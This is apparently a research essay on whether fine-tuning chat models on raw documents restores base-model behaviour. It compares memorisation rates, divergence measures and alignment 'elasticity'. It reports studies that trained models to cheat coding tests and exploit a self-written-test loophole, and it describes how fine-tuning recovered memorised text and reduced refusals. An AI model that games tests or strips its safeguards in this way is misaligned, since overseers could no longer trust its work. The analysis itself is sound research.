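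There is better evidence on how far training under one system message spreads to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, worked with two small open chat models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained them on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with and praising the user's answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For each model and behaviour they trained a separate copy under each of 15 system messages, making 120 copies, and tested every copy under the other messages too. They defined

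narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training message − average rate under other messages

leaving out of the average any message that explicitly asks for the behaviour. A high value means that the behaviour stays with the message it was learned under.

Their explanation is that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when not instructed otherwise, which also influences its behaviour under other system messages. Training under a message close to the default changes this shared persona, so the effects spread to other messages, while training under a message that sets up a very different character mostly changes that character.

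To measure how close each system message was to the default, they ran the original model on 10,000 web texts under that message and averaged its internal activity at the last input token. They then compared this average with the one for no added system message. The behaviour tended to be narrower when the message was further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

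Behaviour trained under the message "You are a helpful assistant." spread widely to other messages. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that message and 39% under others, and it cheated on code about 69% of the time in both cases. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit under a message describing a playful, nerdy mentor, the gap in goblin mentions was 62 percentage points.

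The free-writing message begins with almost the same words as the message whose behaviour spread so widely, which suggests that the habit of continuing text would spread too. "Continue the user messages." doesn't describe a character, and it is harder to guess how widely the habit would spread from it.

Both messages also ask for exactly the behaviour in the training data, which may have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which describing a trait in the system message during training made the trait rarer under other messages. The model's general behaviour needs to change less to fit a reply if an instruction already asks for that reply.

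They tested a version of this using reinforcement learning on coding problems with a loophole that let Qwen pass by writing its own test. Openly describing and permitting the loophole in the training message reduced how much the behaviour spread to other contexts, but much of it still spread. When tested without a system message, the model exploited the loophole in 42% of its answers after training under an ordinary programming message, and in 23% after training under the message that permitted it, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. When tested with a message calling it a helpful assistant, the rate fell only from 55% to 45%.

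If text continuation works the same way, the models that Nasr and colleagues trained would probably have continued documents under many other system messages, though less reliably. This is a guess based on other behaviours in much smaller models. The model still acted as an assistant with all four of those behaviours, which included talking about goblins and cheating, whereas prefix-completion fine-tuning is meant to change whether the model acts as an assistant at all. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a message's distance from the default predicts only whether it will give narrower results than other messages, not how far any particular behaviour will spread.

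These results favour leaving the system message empty during training, since a habit learned in the default setting should spread the most. Someone who wants to keep the assistant available can instead train under a specific system message. Zhao and colleagues did this with a penalty for changing the model's responses in the default setting, and goblin mentions under other messages fell from 39% to under 5%, without falling under the training message. The same penalty might produce a model that continues documents under one system message and works as a normal assistant under the rest.

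With an open model, researchers can also check which part of the input the new behaviour depends on. Zhao and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt, then replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity at chosen tokens with the original's. For behaviours that stayed tied to one system message, replacing the activity at the beginning of the prompt, which includes that message, had the larger effect. For behaviours that had spread, the markers that open the assistant's turn mattered more. In a model trained to cheat on code under the helpful-assistant message, replacing the activity at those markers in a single layer cut the rate of cheating from 72% to 46%. The same experiment on a LLaMA-2-Chat model trained on PileSubset would show whether it continues text because of the system message or because it has learned to write documents in the assistant's turn.

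## How close does the result come to the original base model?

Few researchers have compared a reverted model with the base model it was meant to recover, and the results depend heavily on what they measured. A reverted model's loss can look almost identical to the base model's. But reverted versions of Meta's largest Llama 2 model reproduced memorised text at either 3% or 35% of the base model's rate, depending on the training documents.

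### Ways of measuring closeness

The easiest measure is loss on text held back from training. If a reverted model predicts web pages as well as the base model did, the two losses will be equal. The LLaMA-2 models that Zhang and colleagues restored had roughly the same loss as the base model, but some scored lower on knowledge questions.

Loss does measure the match exactly on one kind of text, which is text that the base model itself wrote, sampled from its own probabilities. For such text,

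average loss of reverted model − average loss of base model = average D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. On anyone else's text, the difference in loss can be zero while the models disagree. It can even be negative, because a model fine-tuned on web pages may come to predict web pages better than the base model did.

Measuring D directly requires the base model's probabilities, so nobody outside OpenAI can do it for gpt-oss. D can also be very small even when the reverted model sometimes replies like a chatbot. Suppose the model agrees with its base model everywhere except at the first token after the prefix, where it has a 5% chance of starting a chatbot's reply. The base model would almost never do this. D at that token is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and averaged over a 500-token document it is about 0.0001. A researcher would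 probably call that a near-perfect match, although one document in twenty turns into a conversation. Reporting D separately for the first few tokens would help, as would reading a few hundred outputs.

Many users want varied output from a base model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares model-written texts with human originals on several dimensions of style. A base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, did very well on a dimension where most other models failed. Some texts from one instruction-tuned model had almost the same score as each other, however much the originals differed.

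The loss of variety seems to be a matter of degree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) added between 0% and 125% of the instruction-tuning weight change to the base weights of two model families with public base versions. As the fraction grew, the models' samples moved steadily further from the probabilities they were supposed to follow. A model that has only partly reverted might therefore have regained only part of its variety. But greater variety alone doesn't show that a model has reverted, because sampling more randomly or damaging the weights also increases it.

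The rate of memorised text is the measure with the most data, and it is unusually sensitive because a match has to run for 50 tokens. If a base model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces all 50 tokens 61% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.93, it does so less than 3% of the time, although the loss on the passage rises by only 0.06. A reverted model could therefore have nearly the same loss as the base model and still recite far less memorised text.

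Measuring how often a model recites memorised text ignores most of what it writes, since even base models seldom recite. The rate also varies widely between base models, even those of similar size. When Nasr and colleagues sampled a billion tokens from each of nine open base models, memorised text made up 0.094% of the output of OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and 1.438% of the output of RedPajama (7 billion). We can therefore use a reverted model's rate to judge how close it is to its own base model only if we know that base model's rate.

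Comparing weights is even less informative. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between base and chat weights for all seven official pairs in the study, where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction. A reverted model would almost certainly score as high, but this wouldn't show that the reversion worked, because ordinary chat models already do. The effective rank of the weights, which roughly counts how many independent directions they use, barely changes after post-training. Altaf found that it also barely changes after adding random noise as large as the post-training change, even when that noise cuts accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60% to 5%.

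### Memorised text from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues gave each model 1,000 five-token prompts from Wikipedia and searched the same nine terabytes of web text for matches to its output. They tested each chat model before fine-tuning, after training on PileSubset (ordinary documents), and after training on DivergentSubset (passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced).

| Model | Memorised tokens | Completions containing memorised text |
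|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chat version | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| GPT-3.5 after PileSubset | 4.27% | 10.23% |
| GPT-3.5 after DivergentSubset | 16.87% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4, chat version | 0.60% | 0.97% |
| GPT-4 after PileSubset | 4.8% | 11.49% |
| GPT-4 after DivergentSubset | 11.35% | 20.46% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2.48% | 4.76% |

The increases are far too large to be due to chance. The exact multiples are less reliable, because the figure for the GPT-3.5 chat version is based on about three completions. Nasr and colleagues also report 0.02% for this model, but that figure comes from a separate sample of 50 million tokens and isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Their paper gives the increase after DivergentSubset as 210 times in one place, using the 0.08% baseline, and as over 900 times in another, apparently using the 0.02%.

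The two tests may differ in more than size. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 2.48% with the 1,000 prompts and at least 0.85% in the earlier test, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce.

The fine-tuned models usually began by writing new text. In the versions trained on DivergentSubset, the first memorised passage started on average at token 71 for GPT-3.5 and token 104 for GPT-4. One published example describes the cranberry plant in general terms before discussing its medical uses. A base model would be expected to behave this way, so this is reasonable evidence that these models had gone back to continuing text by default.

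The table can't show how close the fine-tuned models came to the original base models, because OpenAI has never released the base models. The closest substitute is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. After either kind of fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 recited more than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did, but post-training may have lowered the instruct model's rate too. The true base model's rate could be 3%, 5% or 15%, and each would lead to a different conclusion about the two fine-tuned versions.

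### The comparison with Llama 2

Meta published both base and chat versions of Llama 2, so Nasr and colleagues could repeat the test and compare the reverted models with the original base models. The percentages in brackets are each reverted model's rate divided by the base model's.

| Size | Base model | Chat model | After PileSubset | After DivergentSubset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.06% (9%) | 0.3% (43%) |
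| 13 billion | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% (7%) | 0.95% (68%) |
| 70 billion | 4.11% | 0.0% | 0.12% (3%) | 1.44% (35%) |

None of the chat models reproduced any memorised text in 1,000 completions. Fine-tuning brought some back in every case, but never as much as the base model produced. At 70 billion parameters, 96 of the base model's completions contained memorised text, compared with 4 after fine-tuning on PileSubset and 37 after fine-tuning on DivergentSubset. The counts for the smallest model are too low to conclude much. Its base version reproduced memorised text in 13 completions and its DivergentSubset version in 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

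The PileSubset column is more relevant to building a stand-in for a base model, because those documents are ordinary text, much like FineWeb. After training on ordinary documents, the largest Llama 2 model recited at about one thirty-fourth of the base model's rate. In this respect at least, it had not recovered the base model's distribution.

Much of the memorised text that the PileSubset model failed to produce must still have been in the weights. Training on DivergentSubset started from the same chat model and used the same number of documents and the same settings, but the resulting model produced twelve times as much memorised text. The DivergentSubset passages came from ChatGPT, so Nasr and colleagues had not selected them for being memorised by Llama.

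The cause of the rest of the gap is less clear. Nasr and colleagues find it plausible that a stronger method would recover more. Post-training or the fine-tuning itself may also have erased some of the passages by changing the weights that stored them. As the 50-token calculation shows, even a small drop in confidence at each token would produce most of the gap. Measuring the fine-tuned model's loss on passages that the base model recites would help distinguish these explanations, since a forgotten passage would have a much higher loss than one the model only just fails to complete.

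The prompts may also have differed. A base model normally receives the five tokens as bare text, while a chat model receives them inside its template, after a system message. If Nasr and colleagues followed that practice, the comparison reflects the prompt format as well as the weights.

Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result with Llama 3.1 405B, and it held across languages. After training only on English text, the model reproduced large parts of two French novels. But it is easier to score highly on their measure, which counts any words reproduced in at least one of 100 attempts. A model with a 3% chance of reciting a passage would recite it at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time, so it would score almost the same as a model that recites it every time. The measure therefore shows which text a model can still produce, but two models with very different output distributions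 can have nearly the same score.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Most of the memorised text seems to survive in the chat model, and fine-tuning lets the model produce it again, though possibly much less often than the base model would.

### Why more recitation is not always a closer match

In the tables, more memorised text indicates a more complete reversal only up to the base model's own rate. A model that answered every prompt with the text of a software licence would score close to 100% but would be a very poor copy of any base model.

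The ChatGPT results suggest that training on DivergentSubset pushes a model in that direction. Compared with PileSubset, DivergentSubset roughly doubled the share of GPT-3.5's completions that contained memorised text but quadrupled the share of memorised tokens, so the completions with memorised text must have contained more of it. If all completions were about the same length, memorised text made up an average of 42% of these completions after training on PileSubset and 71% after DivergentSubset. The same calculation gives 43% for the Llama 2 70B base model and 52% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The DivergentSubset version of GPT-3.5 seems to have learned to keep reciting once it started.

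A rate close to the base model's can also be misleading. Roughly,

rate of memorised text = share of output that continues documents × rate of recitation within that share

Suppose the base model always continues documents and 4% of what it writes is memorised. A reverted model that still behaved as an assistant half the time would have the same overall rate if 8% of its document continuations were memorised. The 35% for Llama 2 70B after DivergentSubset could likewise combine an incomplete reversal with an exaggerated tendency to recite, so it doesn't mean that the model is 35% of the way back to the base model.

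### Finishing a chosen document

In their targeted experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models the opening of a document and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched exactly. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 succeeded more than 75% of the time on passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. On excerpts from published books, it succeeded about 4% of the time, and it matched at least 75 tokens about 2.5% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded on about 6% of the book excerpts.

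The 75% result shows that fine-tuning gives reliable access to strongly memorised text, but these were easy cases because ChatGPT had already recited every one of them during the repeated-word experiments. Failures on the book passages are hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the books were in the training data. The model may have forgotten a passage, never memorised it, or never seen it.

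Fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI when given only the title and the first 400 characters. It did worse on randomly chosen articles from the same period. The articles in the lawsuit may be ones that models had memorised unusually well, so results on them can't be generalised to the newspaper as a whole.

The targeted tests give the model far more context than five tokens from Wikipedia do. The book prompts averaged 315 tokens, enough to identify the document and show that the text is prose to be continued. These tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about what is stored in the weights but little about how the model would continue an arbitrary short prefix. None of the targeted tests involved a model with a known base version.

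### What gpt-oss-20b-base produces

There is much less evidence about Morris's gpt-oss-20b-base. Morris's model card shows the model's continuations of several short prompts. It continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about who is the president of Peru, how many ounces are in a pound, and who wrote Harry Potter. It continues "Hello!" as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida, and "google.com/" with a string of advertising and tracking codes.

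The question "What is your favorite coding language?" is a good test because it addresses "you" and a chat model would normally answer it. The fine-tuned model instead continues with "Let me know in the comments." Its default behaviour has clearly changed in these samples.

Other outputs contain errors. A passage about why the sky is blue has stray spaces inside words. A description of the Carmen Sandiego computer game calls its heroine "Caban Sandiego". Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", the model gets the next two lines right, then ends the fourth with "outgimbling" where Carroll wrote "outgrabe", and makes up the rest. These faults could come from OpenAI's pretraining, from Morris's fine-tuning or from chance, and nobody can tell which without the original base model's outputs for the same prompts. The original base model probably knew "Jabberwocky" well, since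 the poem is all over the web, but a base model sampled at random also makes mistakes, and web pages are full of typing errors.

The samples also lack a simpler comparison with the unmodified chat model's output on the same bare text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, writes text resembling pretraining data when given only the start-of-text marker, without further fine-tuning. Morris's prompts did not work on gpt-oss, so it may be less likely to produce such text. Even so, showing gpt-oss's output before and after fine-tuning would make clear how much the fine-tuning changed and how much comes from leaving out the chat template.

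According to VentureBeat, Morris tried six book excerpts in short tests and found that the model could reproduce passages word for word from three of them. This is good evidence that some memorised text survived OpenAI's post-training, since fine-tuning on web pages seen once at a very low learning rate is unlikely to have taught the model the books. The result can't be compared with the 4% rate that Nasr and colleagues found for books, because Morris tried only six excerpts and chose them himself, and famous passages are much easier to recite than random ones.

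The reverted model also refuses less than the original chat model, but this too doesn't show that it matches the base model.

Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", though not its weights. The evidence supports part of this claim. The model writes like a web page, no longer reasons step by step by default, and can recite at least some books. But no one has published the size of the error, and we can't estimate it from sample outputs, because a model that had only learned to imitate FineWeb would produce similar ones.

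*Forgetting in Language Models* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with general text mixed in to limit forgetting. Because Meta has not released Llama 3's pretraining data, one version instead used data from OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper suggests that this may have taught the model a new distribution and so made the forgetting worse. FineWeb is likewise a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished data, so it could cause the same problem, though Morris's gentle training would limit any damage.

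### Which base model is the right standard?

A comparison also requires deciding what counts as the original base model. Developers increasingly add more maths, code and sometimes examples of instructions towards the end of pretraining. After this stage, a model may already be able to answer questions in a chat-like format.

Arcee AI, a small American company, made the problem visible in January 2026 when it released three versions of Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, all from one training run. Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. Trinity-Large-Base is the model at the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is an earlier checkpoint, from 10 trillion tokens. *Trinity Large*, the company's announcement, says that most models released as "base" have been trained on some instruction data and that TrueBase has not. Arcee also saved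 TrueBase before annealing, when the developer lowers the learning rate to settle the weights. VentureBeat's report on the release says that instruction data usually enters in the later phases of pretraining, which TrueBase had not reached.

The amount of instruction data in the full base model is less clear. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists it as "None". But *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage near the end of training that used about 117 billion tokens to teach the model to handle longer inputs. The data included FLAN, a well-known collection of instructions and answers, and other instruction-style maths and code data, added to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The card may mean only that Arcee had not yet done any separate instruction tuning. The whole stage was less than 1% of the training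 tokens, and instruction data was only part of it, but experiments with reverted models show that a few thousand documents near the end of training can change a model's default behaviour.

Even TrueBase learned partly from machine-written text. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the full corpus included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rewriting web pages, sometimes as question-and-answer pairs. They say the mixture was the same in all three phases apart from extra maths and code later on, so TrueBase presumably trained on many of these pairs. It may well therefore answer some questions that an older base model would have continued with more questions.

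The two base versions differ a good deal in ability. Arcee AI's model card *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* reports that TrueBase scores 48% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, while the full base model scores 65%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the scores are 81% and 83%. These gaps can't be attributed to instruction data alone, because the full base model also trained on 7 trillion more tokens, including more maths and code, and went through annealing.

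If someone reverted Trinity-Large-Preview, the fair standard would be Trinity-Large-Base, since post-training began there. A short run on web documents can't be expected to undo the effects of 7 trillion tokens of further pretraining, and undoing them would needlessly make the model worse at maths. TrueBase is the better standard for how a model behaves before anyone has deliberately shown it instructions. People who say they want "the base model back" sometimes want a model like that, and a reverted model may disappoint them even if it perfectly matches the checkpoint where post-training began.

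The same ambiguity affects gpt-oss. If OpenAI included instruction data or a lot of synthetic text late in pretraining, the true base model might answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris". The list of quiz questions that Morris's model produces would then be a sign that it differs from the original.

The released base model is sometimes not the one the instruction-tuned model was trained from. Altaf checked OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the instruction-tuned version and the main release of the base model, so the two did not start from the same random weights. The starting point appears to be a checkpoint on a separate branch, which has a similarity of 0.995 with the instruction-tuned model. A researcher who reverted the instruction-tuned model and compared it with the main base release would find differences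 unrelated to the method.

### The missing measurement

Nasr and colleagues published their results in 2025, but they developed the method in late 2023 and early 2024, for models that are now several generations old. No later study seems to have compared a model reverted by prefix-completion fine-tuning with its original base model, and none seems to have measured how far the two models' predictions diverge. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they used a different training task.

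The experiment would not be hard. Llama 3.1, Trinity Large and several sizes of Qwen have public base and chat versions. A researcher could revert the chat model, run all three versions on the same prefixes, and compute

share recovered = 1 − D(base, reverted) / D(base, chat)

where each D is an average over the prefixes. If the chat model's divergence from the base model were 0.5 and the reverted model's were 0.1, the training would have removed 80% of the difference. A negative share would mean that the reverted model had ended up further from the base model than the chat model was. It would be worth computing the share separately for web pages, fiction, dialogues and direct questions, because a good average could hide a failure on any of them.

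Fine-tuning the base model itself on the same documents with the same settings would also help explain the remaining distance between the reverted model and the base model. Any change must come from the documents, since the base model has no post-training to undo. If the base model ended up about as far from its original state as the reverted model is, the choice of corpus would be the likely cause, and a better corpus might fix it. If the base model hardly changed, the remaining distance would probably be left over from post-training.

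According to VentureBeat, Morris planned to extend his work on recovering base models to instruction-tuned models that do not reason step by step, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. Where Alibaba has released the original base model, comparing it with the recovered one could show how large the method's error is.

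## Why is so little training enough?

Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to continue documents with 1,000 training examples, and Morris got gpt-oss to do so with at most 197 million tokens. A popular explanation is that post-training leaves the base model's knowledge and abilities mostly unchanged and mainly affects how the model responds, so a little training in the other direction can undo it. The evidence supports this for some parts of assistant behaviour, but for others, post-training seems to change the model more deeply.

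Part of the explanation doesn't depend on post-training being thin. Suppose a chat model has a 99% probability of treating a bare prefix as a message, and training must reduce that to 1%. The log-odds must fall by about 9.2, which is a large change, but only one quantity has to change, and every document pushes it in the same direction, whatever the document is about. A fact about plant biology, by contrast, may appear in only one document out of thousands. A short training run is therefore much better at changing a default than at teaching or erasing knowledge.

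### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known statement of the thin-layer view. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a few examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

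"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and replies (about 750,000 tokens) with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges rated the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, on 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

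The strongest evidence comes from dialogue. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and 45% of its replies in ten longer test conversations were excellent. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training data and trained the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversations work, so it had probably learned that in pretraining, and the examples made conversational behaviour its default.

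LIMA was a less reliable assistant than commercial models. Only 13 of its training prompts were toxic or malicious, and it replied safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak reply. So although LIMA shows how little training it takes to get a recognisable assistant, we can't use it to judge how much heavy post-training has changed a model such as GPT-4.

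It also tests the change from base model to assistant, whereas prefix-completion fine-tuning goes the other way. If a small change turns a base model into an assistant, then a small change can also reverse this, but someone without the base model still has to find that change.

Critics have objected that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "format". Some found that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples. Others found that retraining only a model's output layer is not enough for reasoning tasks. In reply, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a length:

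C(task, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, scores at least δ on the task

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a LoRA update. The hypothesis is then that the minimum program length is small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. No procedure can compute this minimum, so they looked for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound on it.

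Some of the bounds are very low. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. On a test of instruction following, all three models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

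We can make a similar rough estimate for reversal. Nasr and colleagues trained on at most 5 million characters in their known-document format. A good language model can compress English prose to around one bit per character, so the data contain at most about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. Making ChatGPT continue documents by default took roughly that much information. Matching the original base model's distribution could take far more, and nobody seems to have estimated how much.

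Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that, in one sense, post-training has a large effect. To get the best GSM8K score from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, they needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, which is as large as the model itself. After post-training, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits raised it little further, partly because the post-training data included GSM8K training problems. A short fine-tuning run on web pages puts little pressure on the model to lose such skills, so a reverted model might remain better at maths than its base model. That would make it more useful but a less accurate copy of the base model.

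### Elasticity

According to the thin-layer view, alignment changes little in a model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, that an aligned model tends to return towards its pretraining distribution when it is fine-tuned further. They call this tendency elasticity.

The argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, using about −log₂ p bits for a token to which it gave probability p, so lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the code. Suppose a model of limited capacity has to compress 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 10 billion tokens of alignment data. Adding 0.0001 bits per token to the code for the pretraining text lengthens the total code by 1 billion bits, the same as adding 0.1 bits per token to the code for the alignment data. If new data compete for capacity,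 the model can therefore give up a lot of accuracy on the alignment data to avoid a tiny loss on the pretraining text, so the larger corpus would have more influence on the model.

The theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (the later fine-tuning):

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

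Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised compression rates on the first two datasets, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". With the numbers above, k is 1,000, so adding a little new data changes the rate on the alignment set about 1,000 times as fast as the rate on the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

The theorem assumes that the datasets are unrelated and that the probabilities of texts in each follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. I think the assumption that the model fits all three datasets at once is a more important limitation.

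In real fine-tuning, the loss is computed only on the new documents, so the pretraining corpus can't directly affect training. Any influence it has must come through the structure that pretraining left in the weights, which the theorem doesn't describe.

Ji and colleagues' theorem also has a sign problem. They define the normalised rate as a constant minus the code length, so a rise means better compression, yet they interpret the rise in the theorem as a loss of performance. The proof follows the definition, so the theorem literally implies that adding a little unrelated data makes the alignment set easier to compress, because the extra text spreads the model's probability more evenly. The factor k may still be a fair guide to how sensitive each dataset is, but the theorem doesn't establish that alignment is what the model loses.

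To test what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved three successive checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, across three datasets, training loss was lower when a later checkpoint was trained on an earlier one's outputs. The gap was sometimes large (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on one dataset) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

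The results are impressively consistent, but a model's loss on another model's outputs depends partly on how predictable those outputs are. If the later checkpoints wrote more varied replies, training an earlier checkpoint on them would give a higher loss even without any resistance.

In the second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, that were pretrained on more text.

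A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, but it wouldn't explain why the models that started higher ended up lower, so something like rebound does seem to be happening. It is less clear whether the models were returning to their pretraining distribution, because unfavourable reviews and unsafe replies are not typical pretraining text, and the scores measured sentiment and safety, not distance from the base model.

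In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, chosen in three ways. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each resulting model from the base model and from the original chat model.

| Chat model | Examples chosen | Divergence from base model | Divergence from chat model |
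|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, left both models closest to their base models. These examples were mostly tasks with short answers, unlike the long answers chat models tend to give. The opening of a document also differs from a chat model's usual output, so prefix-completion fine-tuning may benefit from the same effect. But the table omits the divergence between each chat model and its base model before fine-tuning, so we can't calculate how much of that divergence the training removed. Llama in particular stayed much closer to the chat model.

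Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the chat model's weights back towards the base model's. They found a weak tendency in the final layer, in different components for the two models they tested, and none in the middle layers. This is little evidence that training generally pulls chat models back to their base weights.

Ji and colleagues want to explain why a model would drift back towards pretraining even when the new data don't resemble pretraining text. Prefix-completion fine-tuning may not need such an explanation, because web documents do resemble pretraining text, and ordinary training on them already pushes the model roughly in that direction.

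### How much changes inside the model

If post-training is a thin layer, base and chat models should look similar inside. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the difference between their weights as

σ = Σ |W_base − W_chat| / (Σ |W_base| + Σ |W_chat|)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average σ was 0.016. It was below 0.05 for every pair of models tested and smaller in larger models. Because the denominator of σ adds the weights of both models, the change relative to the base model alone is about twice as large, or roughly 3%.

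Altaf's experiment with random noise showed that a three per cent change in the weights, the same size as the change from post-training, can wreck a model's maths. The direction of the change matters more than its size. Wu and colleagues found better evidence that base and chat models are close. They fine-tuned a base model on 2,000 examples and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, which usually gave better results than fine-tuning the chat model directly. With LoRA, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score on nine knowledge tests from 63.7 to 65.0, while direct fine-tuning lowered it to 61.1. An update learned on one model would be unlikely to work on the other if post-training had thoroughly rearranged the network.

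The assistant character also has roots in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had chat models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's activity in its normal assistant character, which gave a direction in the model's activity that they call the Assistant Axis.

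They then took this direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activity of the matching base models. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each strength of the added direction. Pushing towards the assistant end led to more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned more traits such as friendly, kind and helpful.

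The base models already had a direction for helpful people, and post-training seems to have built the assistant on it, adding associations such as being an AI. The account by Marks and colleagues would predict this.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the assistant character. When they pushed chat models away from that character, the models took on other identities more readily. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it described being born in São Paulo. But the model was still answering a question, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model loses the habit of replying.

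### A preference that reaches beyond the assistant's replies

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that the assistant's preferences affect what the model expects other people to write. We would not expect this if the assistant were only a character that the model plays on its own turns.

The test, which Marks and colleagues devised for an Anthropic model, uses an unfinished message from a user. The user describes two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and says that a coin flip will decide which one the assistant must do. The message breaks off just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. Nguyen combined ten harmless and ten harmful tasks, varying their order and which side of the coin went with which task, to make 400 items. The measure was

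bias = average of [ p(result that selects the harmless task) − p(result that selects the harmful task) ]

with the two probabilities scaled to add up to one.

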